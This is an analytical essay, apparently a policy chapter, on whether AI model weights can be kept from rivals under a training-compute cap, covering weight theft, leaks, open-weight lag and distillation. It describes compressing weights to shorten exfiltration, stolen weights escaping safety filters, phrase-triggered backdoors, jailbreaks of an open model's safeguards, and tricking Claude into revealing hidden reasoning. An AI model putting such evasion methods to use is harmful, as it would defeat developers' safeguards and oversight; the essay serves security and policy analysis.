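Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, typically by a factor of up to four. They can't compress them much further because the compressed model has to work immediately and at full speed. A thief doesn't have these constraints, and can compress the file until the model barely works, then repair it after the theft with some further training.

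For a model about the size of GPT-4, the highest values that Brown and colleagues allow for the thief, together with a 0.1% daily chance of detection, give these results:

| Outgoing traffic in which the theft has to go unnoticed | Full file | Chance of success | File compressed 32 times | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Heavier | 118 days | 89% | 4 days | 99.6% |

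The results depend heavily on the assumed 0.1% daily chance of detection, which the researchers call highly situational. If the chance were 1%, the 118-day theft would succeed about 31% of the time and the four-day theft about 96%. At either rate, compression can shorten a theft from months to days. But the calculation describes a hypothetical attack and leaves out the possibility that the compression work would itself expose the intruder.

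It also leaves open how capable the thief's copy would be. The researchers ran their main tests on small models. Compressing one with 1.5 billion weights roughly fourteenfold and then repairing it lowered its score from 56.5% to 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. The repair used a billion tokens of text, about one seven-thousandth of the model's original training text. At roughly 28-fold compression, which is closer to the factor in the table, the score fell to 48.4%. A model with 7 billion weights lost more, dropping from 70.5% to 61.2% after only about sevenfold compression, though its repair was much shorter.

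Larger models may survive compression better. When the researchers compressed a model with 70 billion weights by up to 160 times, the weights changed surprisingly little, but they didn't run the full exams to see whether its abilities survived. A thief who compressed a frontier model to steal it faster would probably get a somewhat damaged copy, but nobody has published a test measuring the damage.

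Brown and colleagues tried three defences:

- They trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress. This raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10%.
- They had the server keep rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. The researchers then found a way to undo the rearrangement for a single layer of the model, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.
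- They hid a watermark in the weights, recording where and when the owner had stored that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it in full after further training. They did not test whether someone who set out to remove it could do so.

They recommend the watermark as cheap and effective, but it only helps after the weights are stolen. Strict limits on outgoing data look more useful for keeping the weights in, because they directly make a theft take longer. Anthropic's list of controls includes such limits.

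### The public record

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Neither seems to have involved a break-in.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, in February 2023 and gave the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but too many people already had them. Within two weeks a programmer had run a version on a laptop, and a group at Stanford had turned the smallest model into a chatbot for a few hundred dollars. In June two American senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to complain. In July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The leak may have encouraged Meta to release its models openly, but the company had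 been sharing its research models for years and might well have published Llama 2 anyway.

In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, a closed model from the French company Mistral. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He said the leaked file was a compressed and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had trained starting from Llama 2. Mistral did not force its removal, and hobbyists kept modifying it. A month later Mistral released a stronger model, Mistral Large, without publishing its weights.

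In the best-known criminal case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips and software that Google uses in its AI data centres, but included no model weights. While still at Google, Ding took a senior post at one Chinese start-up and founded another. Google discovered the copying around the end of 2023. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files could help a company build a better data centre for training models, but the company would still have to do the training.

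Several security lapses followed in spring 2026. In March, leaked documents described Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic had not yet announced (Curry, 2026, *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns*). Anthropic had left the details in a publicly accessible database, according to *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Patricia Miller, 2026). The company then accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 files of its source code for about three hours. In April, on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, a small group of outsiders started using it with the help of someone who worked for a contractor.

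Anthropic's August report probably describes the same incident. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use its models, including a preview version of Mythos, which remained accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic says that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody accessed the weights.

OpenAI had a smaller accident that April, when a menu in Codex, its programming tool, briefly offered some subscribers GPT-5.5 and other unreleased models. Patricia Miller notes that this exposed no weights either. So the lapses at the two companies exposed documents and source code and allowed some unauthorised use, but did not leak any model weights.

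No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the secret theft of a frontier model's weights. This makes it unlikely that such thefts are common and careless, but it is only weak evidence that no capable state has managed one. RAND reports that most sophisticated intruders go undiscovered for years, and national security experts told its researchers that the victims of most top-level state operations never come to light. A company that discovered a theft would also have reasons to keep quiet.

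### Why a stolen model needs no proof test

A test ban raised the last of the three barriers that faced a thief with a warhead design, which was proving that the weapon worked. That barrier barely exists for a thief with a stolen AI model.

The thief can test the copy on a benchmark. If the benchmark has 10,000 questions and the model generates 1,000 tokens in answer to each, or 10 million in total, a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in under an hour and a half. Real systems generate text more slowly, and a model this size needs several chips just to hold it, but the test still takes only hours. The developer has usually published the model's scores on well-known benchmarks, so the thief can compare the copy's scores with those. If the developer sells access to the model, the thief can also put the same questions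 to the original and compare the answers.

Outsiders cannot see any of this. The exam can run in any server room and uses about 1/500 of the 10²¹ FLOP at which the draft treaty's safety rules for training begin to apply.

Panofsky's argument that the test ban would protect secrets therefore doesn't apply to a cap on training. A stolen model is as useful under a cap as it was before. The cap probably makes it more valuable, since a state that may no longer train its own model has more reason to steal one.

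A stolen copy of a model can lack restrictions that paying customers face. Anthropic sells a model called Fable 5 that has exactly the same weights as Mythos 5, which it offers only by invitation, but Fable 5 has more filters that block dangerous requests. Those filters are separate software, so someone who stole the weights would avoid them.

If the thief had compressed the copy heavily, it would need repair. By the rule of thumb for training compute, repairing a model of GPT-4's supposed size by training it on a billion tokens would take about 10²² FLOP. That is enough to fall under the draft treaty's safety rules, but only a hundredth of its cap.

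The other is sabotage. An AI developer could plant faults in its own weights, much as Agnew feared with weapons codes. Researchers have trained models that behave normally until the input contains a particular phrase, then do something harmful. An ordinary evaluation wouldn't reveal this, so a careful thief would hesitate to trust a stolen model with anything vital. But this gives the thief a reason to keep testing, which a cap on training doesn't prevent.

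### A copy that goes out of date

A stolen warhead design stays useful for decades, while AI models become outdated quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks after LLaMA leaked. Someone who stole the preview version of Mythos in April 2026 would have been a generation behind by July, when British government testers were working with Mythos 5.

A thief has to steal repeatedly to keep up. If it steals the leader's newest model every six months and each theft takes four days, its best model will be about three months behind on average. If each theft takes four months, the average is about seven months. Compression would matter most for repeated theft, which also carries the greatest risk for the thief because each theft is another chance to be caught.

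A stolen model falls behind as newer ones are released, but it can still do everything it could do when it was new. That is enough for many purposes, though not for competing with the leader. Rapid ageing is a strong reason to doubt the value of stolen weights today, but it would be a weaker one under a compute cap, because the cap would slow the leader's progress. If the best permitted model improves only through better training methods, a single successful theft stays valuable for much longer.

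### Weights tied to particular chips

Developers tune their models to the chips they own, so a thief with different chips may have to do some engineering, but this would not prevent them from running the model. Weights are only numbers, and Anthropic runs its models on chips from three makers. RAND thinks that a thief who stole only the weights could also work out the model's general design from their structure. Size is a bigger problem. At two bytes per weight, a model with 1.8 trillion weights takes up 3.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 45 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A state could easily get that many chips, though a hobbyist could not.

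With a technique called confidential computing, the owner encrypts the weights and only a protected part of an approved chip can decrypt them, so someone who copies the file from storage cannot read it. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, but in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use with AI models. The scenario in the compression paper assumes that this protection is missing or that the intruder has already bypassed it.

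If the encryption worked reliably against states, it would do more than any treaty clause to keep a model with its owner, and the freeze argument would regain much of its strength. But attackers can also try to break into the chips themselves, which is one of the 38 attack routes RAND lists. An owner who relied on the encryption alone would depend entirely on the chip maker to keep the model secure.

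### A thief who has to hide the theft

A company that stole a model would want to sell it, and that is hard to do quietly. Users recognised miqu within days from the style of its answers. A rival selling a stolen frontier model would also risk being detected, and would risk lawsuits and sanctions. It could train the model further to disguise it, but the watermark that Brown and colleagues tested survived such training.

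A state has more options, because it can run the model on its own computers for intelligence work, weapons research or breaking into foreign networks without showing the output to outsiders. But to keep the model secret, it has to limit how many people have access, so it can't offer the model to its whole economy or let its universities build on it. It also can't impress anyone with the model while denying that it has it, whereas a state that copied a bomb usually wanted its rivals to know.

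A secret copy is much less useful to a state than the original for commerce and prestige, but nearly as useful for espionage and military research, which governments negotiating a cap would worry about most. The owner might suspect theft if the rival state's work suddenly improved, but would struggle to prove it. Reading a watermark in the weights requires examining the suspected file, which the thief will not hand over.

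## Open-weight releases and how far they trail the frontier

Very few of the AI models whose weights are outside their developers' control were stolen or leaked. Developers published most of them deliberately, by putting the weights on a public website for anyone to download. Models released this way are called open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access only through an app or a programming interface.

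Published models are not quite as good as the leader's best, so a cap on training would still have a lead to freeze. By one measure, the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 was about level with the best closed model on the market three months earlier. By other measures, the lag was as long as ten months.

### What publication gives away

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it, train it further for their own purposes, and study how it works. Running it sometimes takes little hardware. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion for any one token, so generating a token takes about 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model.

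Publishers usually withhold the training data, and often the training code too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared 16 notable open releases with a widely used definition of open source, and none included the data recipe that the definition requires. There are exceptions outside the large companies, such as a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together. Some companies also explain their methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on how it trained its R1 model, but did not release the data.

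Many releases, including Muse Spark Open, have a licence that limits commercial use. This matters to a company that fears a lawsuit but would hardly stop a foreign army.

Publication is also permanent. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair faulty safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights, because people can pass copies on and run them where nobody is watching. They can often also undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Some open models have weak safeguards to begin with. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of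 one Chinese open model in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic sells competing models, so it has an interest in the comparison.

A compute cap cannot undo the release of models that already exceed it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took nearly 6 × 10²⁴. Both are above the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. If states adopted that limit, people in every state, including those that had trained no models themselves, would already have models that nobody could lawfully train any more. The draft would ban possessing them too, but inspectors cannot search every private disk.

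### From Llama to Kimi

Meta did more than any other company to make open releases normal. After the LLaMA leak in 2023, it published Llama 2 and continued to release open models. The high point came in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights and came close to the best closed models at the time. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Its Maverick version scored lower on Epoch AI's index for comparing models than a DeepSeek model released twelve days earlier.

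A year later Meta changed course. It launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model, with only a private preview for selected outside developers. Fortune (2026) called this even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. But Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it hoped to open later versions. In August, Nolan's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026) reported that Meta had published Muse Glimmer, a group of small models for laptops, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Meta released those weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the two are the same model.

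By then Chinese developers dominated the field. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, and it appeared four months after OpenAI's first. American technology shares fell sharply. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody did economically valuable work with R1 and that the alarm was therefore premature. They rate the models of summer 2026 much higher, and say that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich.

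Both companies release new versions every few months. Moonshot went from Kimi K2 in July 2025 to K3 a year later and K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Z.ai published GLM-5 in February 2026 and had reached GLM-5.3 by August. DeepSeek released V4 in the spring. Alibaba has published Qwen models in many sizes since 2023, but Epoch AI's records list Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a programming interface.

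American companies other than Meta also publish model weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Google releases its small Gemma models, and Amazon published the weights of a large model called Ergo on 1 December 2026.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how far several of these models trailed closed models on the day their weights came out. Raschka took each model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

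| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | Summer 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | December 2026 | 175 |

### Why Chinese firms publish

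A company with the best model can charge a high price for it, so it would lose a lot by giving it away. A company a few months behind loses less and gains attention, users and free improvements from outsiders. Mozilla's ranking for 1 September 2026 fits this pattern, with four closed models at the top and four open ones right behind them. Meta's history fits too. According to Nolan, its return to open weights may have been an attempt to regain momentum after its models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, although Mark Zuckerberg said the reason was that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI.

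Chinese companies have further reasons to publish their models. A foreign bank or ministry may not want to send its data to a server in China, but it can run a downloaded model on its own machines. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so they would struggle to serve the whole world themselves. Publishing a model lets others run it on their own chips. Pride and recruitment probably matter too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage and that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work.

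The Chinese government encourages open releases, but the companies' motives are mostly commercial and can change. DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, which Mozilla describes as the first such rise for an open model. Alibaba already keeps some of its larger models closed. If a Chinese company took the lead, it would have the same reason to withhold its weights as OpenAI and Anthropic have now.

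### How far behind

Raschka's figures describe individual models on the day of release, but other researchers have tried to measure the lag more generally. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also has a separate index for hacking skills, which Barry used in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI runs its own hacking tests. Another comparison covers 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

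| Measurement | Skills tested | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | General, public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | General, private questions | 8 to 10 months |

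For its May figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Scores on the index have a margin of error, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This threshold is generous to the open model, and requiring the open model's best-estimate score to be higher raises the average lag from four months to six. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

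AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks and ran it ten times against a simulated company network. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

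Like AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) puts open models behind the best closed ones. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder describes a CAISI chart, starting in early 2025, in which Chinese and American models both improve but the Chinese trend line stays below the American one.

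The comparison of 17 benchmarks instead measures the time between a closed model first passing a threshold and an open model passing the same one. Most of the benchmarks have thresholds at every five percentage points.

### Why the estimates differ

The largest difference in the table is between benchmarks with public questions and those with private ones. When the questions are public, a developer can train its model on them, or on tasks made to resemble them, which raises the model's score faster than its general ability. Epoch AI thinks open developers do more of this, and says its own figures may therefore understate the lag. Private benchmarks can overstate it. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies instead of the developers' own service, and faulty hosting can make a model look worse than it is. The true lag in general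 ability is probably between the public and private figures, and I would not be surprised if the lag in everyday work were larger than on any benchmark.

Cloutier and colleagues still use Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 beat it on the set of benchmarks they chose.

The lag also depends on the skill. Open models seem to catch up a little more slowly in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. In Mozilla's comparison, an open model led at building websites, while closed models kept a clear advantage in professional office work.

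Timing matters too. An open model's lag is shortest on the day it comes out and then grows by one day every day until a better open model replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. If a lag starts at *L* days and the next stronger open model arrives *R* days later, then

average lag = *L* + *R*/2.

A lag that starts at 64 days and grows by a day each day until a successor arrives 100 days later averages 114 days. Raschka's release-day figures are therefore lower than a daily average like Epoch AI's would be for the same models.

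It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of these models into three eras and argue that open developers took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. In the second era, they needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the third, they needed 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. But three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which model starts each era. The 17 benchmarks suggest instead that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

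Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, showed how easily one index can mislead. He drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index, and it reached zero on 3 December 2026. When he repeated the exercise for 18 of the company's benchmarks, the average lag was just under five months and hardly changed. On 3 December, the best open model was still three months behind by Raschka's measure.

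Models released a few months apart can also differ greatly in training compute. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much training compute, though it labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. If the estimate is even roughly right, a follower can get near an older frontier model with a fraction of the compute. Better methods explain some of the saving, and training on the outputs of stronger models may also contribute. Either way, the saving weakens the premise that a follower under a compute cap has no way to match the leader's existing models without more compute.

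### What the laboratories have not released

All these measurements compare models that outsiders can use. A closed developer usually has a better model that it hasn't released, either because it is still testing the model or has decided not to sell it. Epoch AI says developers hold models back for safety, commercial and competitive reasons, and that this is a second way its figures may understate the lag.

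To compare the laboratories themselves, one would have to count from the end of training:

lag between laboratories = measured lag + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay,

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before it released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. For Anthropic's Fable 5 they work with an assumed delay of 114 days. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after Fable 5 came out. If Amazon itself took 30 days to release Ergo, the distance between the two laboratories was 175 + 114 − 30 = 259 days, or about eight and a half months. The published figure is under six.

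Delays like this are not new, as Cloutier and colleagues point out, so they don't necessarily distort comparisons between years. They matter more for estimating the size of the lead on a given day. A government that signed a cap would want to know what its rival's laboratories had finished by the signing date, and public benchmarks can show only the minimum they had achieved.

Secrecy does not keep an ability exclusive for long, though. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. AISI's summer tests did not settle whether open models would make the same advance. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues were reporting that comparable models had arrived, including GLM-5.3. The restriction had given defenders about five months to fix their software.

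### The change in direction

In 2023, open releases gave Chinese developers access to American work. 01.AI, a Beijing start-up, published its Yi-34B model less than four months after Meta released Llama 2. It trained the weights itself but acknowledged using Llama's architecture. Yi-34B scores 117 on Epoch AI's index, while the largest Llama 2 scores 113 with twice as many weights. Meta had given its competitors a working design and a target to beat, so Americans who worried about losing the lead had good reason to worry about its releases.

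By the end of 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months ahead of Ergo, the best American one. A Chinese developer could still learn something from Ergo or Muse Spark Open, but it could download a better model from another Chinese company. Chinese developers probably gain more from one another's releases than from American ones. American developers can also study and build on Chinese models, so the leader now does some of the copying.

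Countries that train no frontier models may benefit most from open-weight releases. A government or company there can download a model a few months behind the best, run it on rented or purchased chips, and keep it even if the developer or the developer's government later objects. Many software developers already choose open-weight models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The service covers only part of the market, because large customers often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

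Open models also push prices down. In September the best one cost 60% as much as the closed leader and scored three points lower on Artificial Analysis's main index. The price gap can be much larger for particular jobs. One full run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that cheap models of nearly equal quality will destroy the leading laboratories' profit margins. This had not happened by August, when they put Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. But a leader that earns less from each model has less to spend on training the next one, so Chinese releases can narrow the lead without giving China any American technology.

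The best American models remain closed, so Chinese developers cannot get them through open releases. Those developers stay within months of the frontier through their own research and what they learn from using closed models.

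## Copying a model through its outputs

A developer can copy much of what a closed model does without obtaining its weights. It asks the model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. AI developers call this distillation. In 2026 American companies and officials accused most of China's leading AI developers of doing it on a huge scale. Several people who train models for a living think the accusers exaggerate how much it helped.

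### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing faulty software, and a competitor's model already does this well. The company proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It collects a large set of tasks, often around a million.
2. It sends each task to the stronger model and saves the reply. If it can, it also saves the reasoning that the model wrote out before the reply.
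3. It throws out the poor replies.
4. It trains its own model to predict the saved text, one token at a time, as it would with any other text.

The original technique, from 2015, trained the weaker model to match the probability that the stronger one gave to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to a model don't reveal those probabilities, so competitors have to train on the text instead. Most closed developers also hide the full reasoning. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the replies are very hard to train on without it, so copiers put much of their effort into extracting it.

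Distillation saves compute because somebody else has already used the compute needed to find the answers. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand attempts to produce one correct solution to learn from. A stronger model, running on its owner's chips, may produce one on the first attempt.

Distillation can require little training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text. By the rule of thumb for training compute, training a model with 32 billion weights on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of what R1 took. That comparison overstates the saving, because the smaller model has already been through long, compute-intensive training of its own. Allowing for this, and for the full range of skills that a good model needs,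 Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer use several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy. For example, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of how it was trained.

Some skills survive the copying better than others. These are the scores of R1 and of three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models after training on R1's answers:

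| Model | Weights used per token | MATH (mathematics problems) | AIME (harder competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest model kept most of R1's score on the easier mathematics, but little of it on the harder problems. Distilled models also tend to do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. The strongest model is often not the best one to copy. Lambert reports that researchers have repeatedly seen training on a particular model's answers make the weaker model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

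Imitation is also only the start of modern training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. The model has to learn from its own attempts at this stage, so a competitor's answers can't replace them. Most of the compute goes into generating those attempts, and the copier has to supply it.

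### Licensed and unlicensed copying

Much distillation is routine. Developers distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and they can also distil open models whose licences allow it. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines did the basic training of its Inkling model independently, then used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later stage, when a model is trained on example answers. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to use answers from GPT or Claude this way.

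The dispute is about developers who break those terms, usually through accounts opened under false names. Even then, the law is unsettled. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global (*AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026) that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither Chinese nor American law clearly defines distillation. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, co-signed by Meta and Microsoft, urging policymakers not to confuse a normal way of building models with unauthorised data collection. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that build open models, and Meta publishes such models, so both had an interest in the outcome.

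### The accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, Moonshot for about a fifth and DeepSeek for under 1%. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from resellers who spread the traffic over thousands of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. Anthropic said it identified the companies from technical traces, including account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax allegedly switched almost half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

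In the same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically. It also said they had found ways around its access restrictions by using other companies' services to hide who they were, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts.

In a memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. He promised to share information with American developers and to look for ways to hold the copiers accountable. But he also wrote that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's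 *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He said the copies only appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost.

The numbers had grown a great deal by Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026):

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
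| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers and kept the exchanges for training.

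EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the American government's claims "groundless and legally unsound". Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai read the April memorandum as a new round of technology controls, prompted by American unease about China's open models. DeepSeek's researchers had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, telling the referees of their Nature paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. Others pointed to the accusers' own record. In covering Anthropic's complaint, Fortune (2026) noted that the company had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion after allegedly downloading their books from pirate libraries. That may weaken Anthropic's moral standing, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts existed.

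### Anthropic's defences

When Claude reasons, Anthropic's servers return an encrypted reference to the reasoning instead of the text, so that a customer can continue the conversation later. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into readable text. Claude would otherwise have summarised its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training, but DeepSeek allegedly got the full text this way. From Fable 5.1 on, Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing the part of a conversation that comes before the reasoning, a common way to trick Claude into revealing it. Anthropic also checks identities and uses software to look for suspicious patterns of requests.

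Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that copiers were getting 90 to 99% less data. The company said that honest customers had requests wrongly blocked in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and that some developers had to update their software.

This is a large reduction if it lasts, but Anthropic can only count the copying it detects, and the copying that remains may still matter. Cutting Alibaba's alleged total by 90 to 99% would leave the equivalent of 1.5 to 15 million exchanges in three months. In February, Anthropic considered 16 million exchanges, from three companies together, a serious threat. Its research also found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected.

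Someone copying a model, like someone stealing one, can also choose whichever model is least protected. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

### How much of the catching up is copying

The best open models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed models by months rather than years. The strongest official explanation came in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. The agencies inferred this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns.

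The size shows that the companies find the answers useful enough to go to considerable trouble for them, but not how much worse their models would be without them. The agencies were also careless about dates in their advisory. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. They may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. They also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks the two models came out too close together for Fable 5 to have made a difference.

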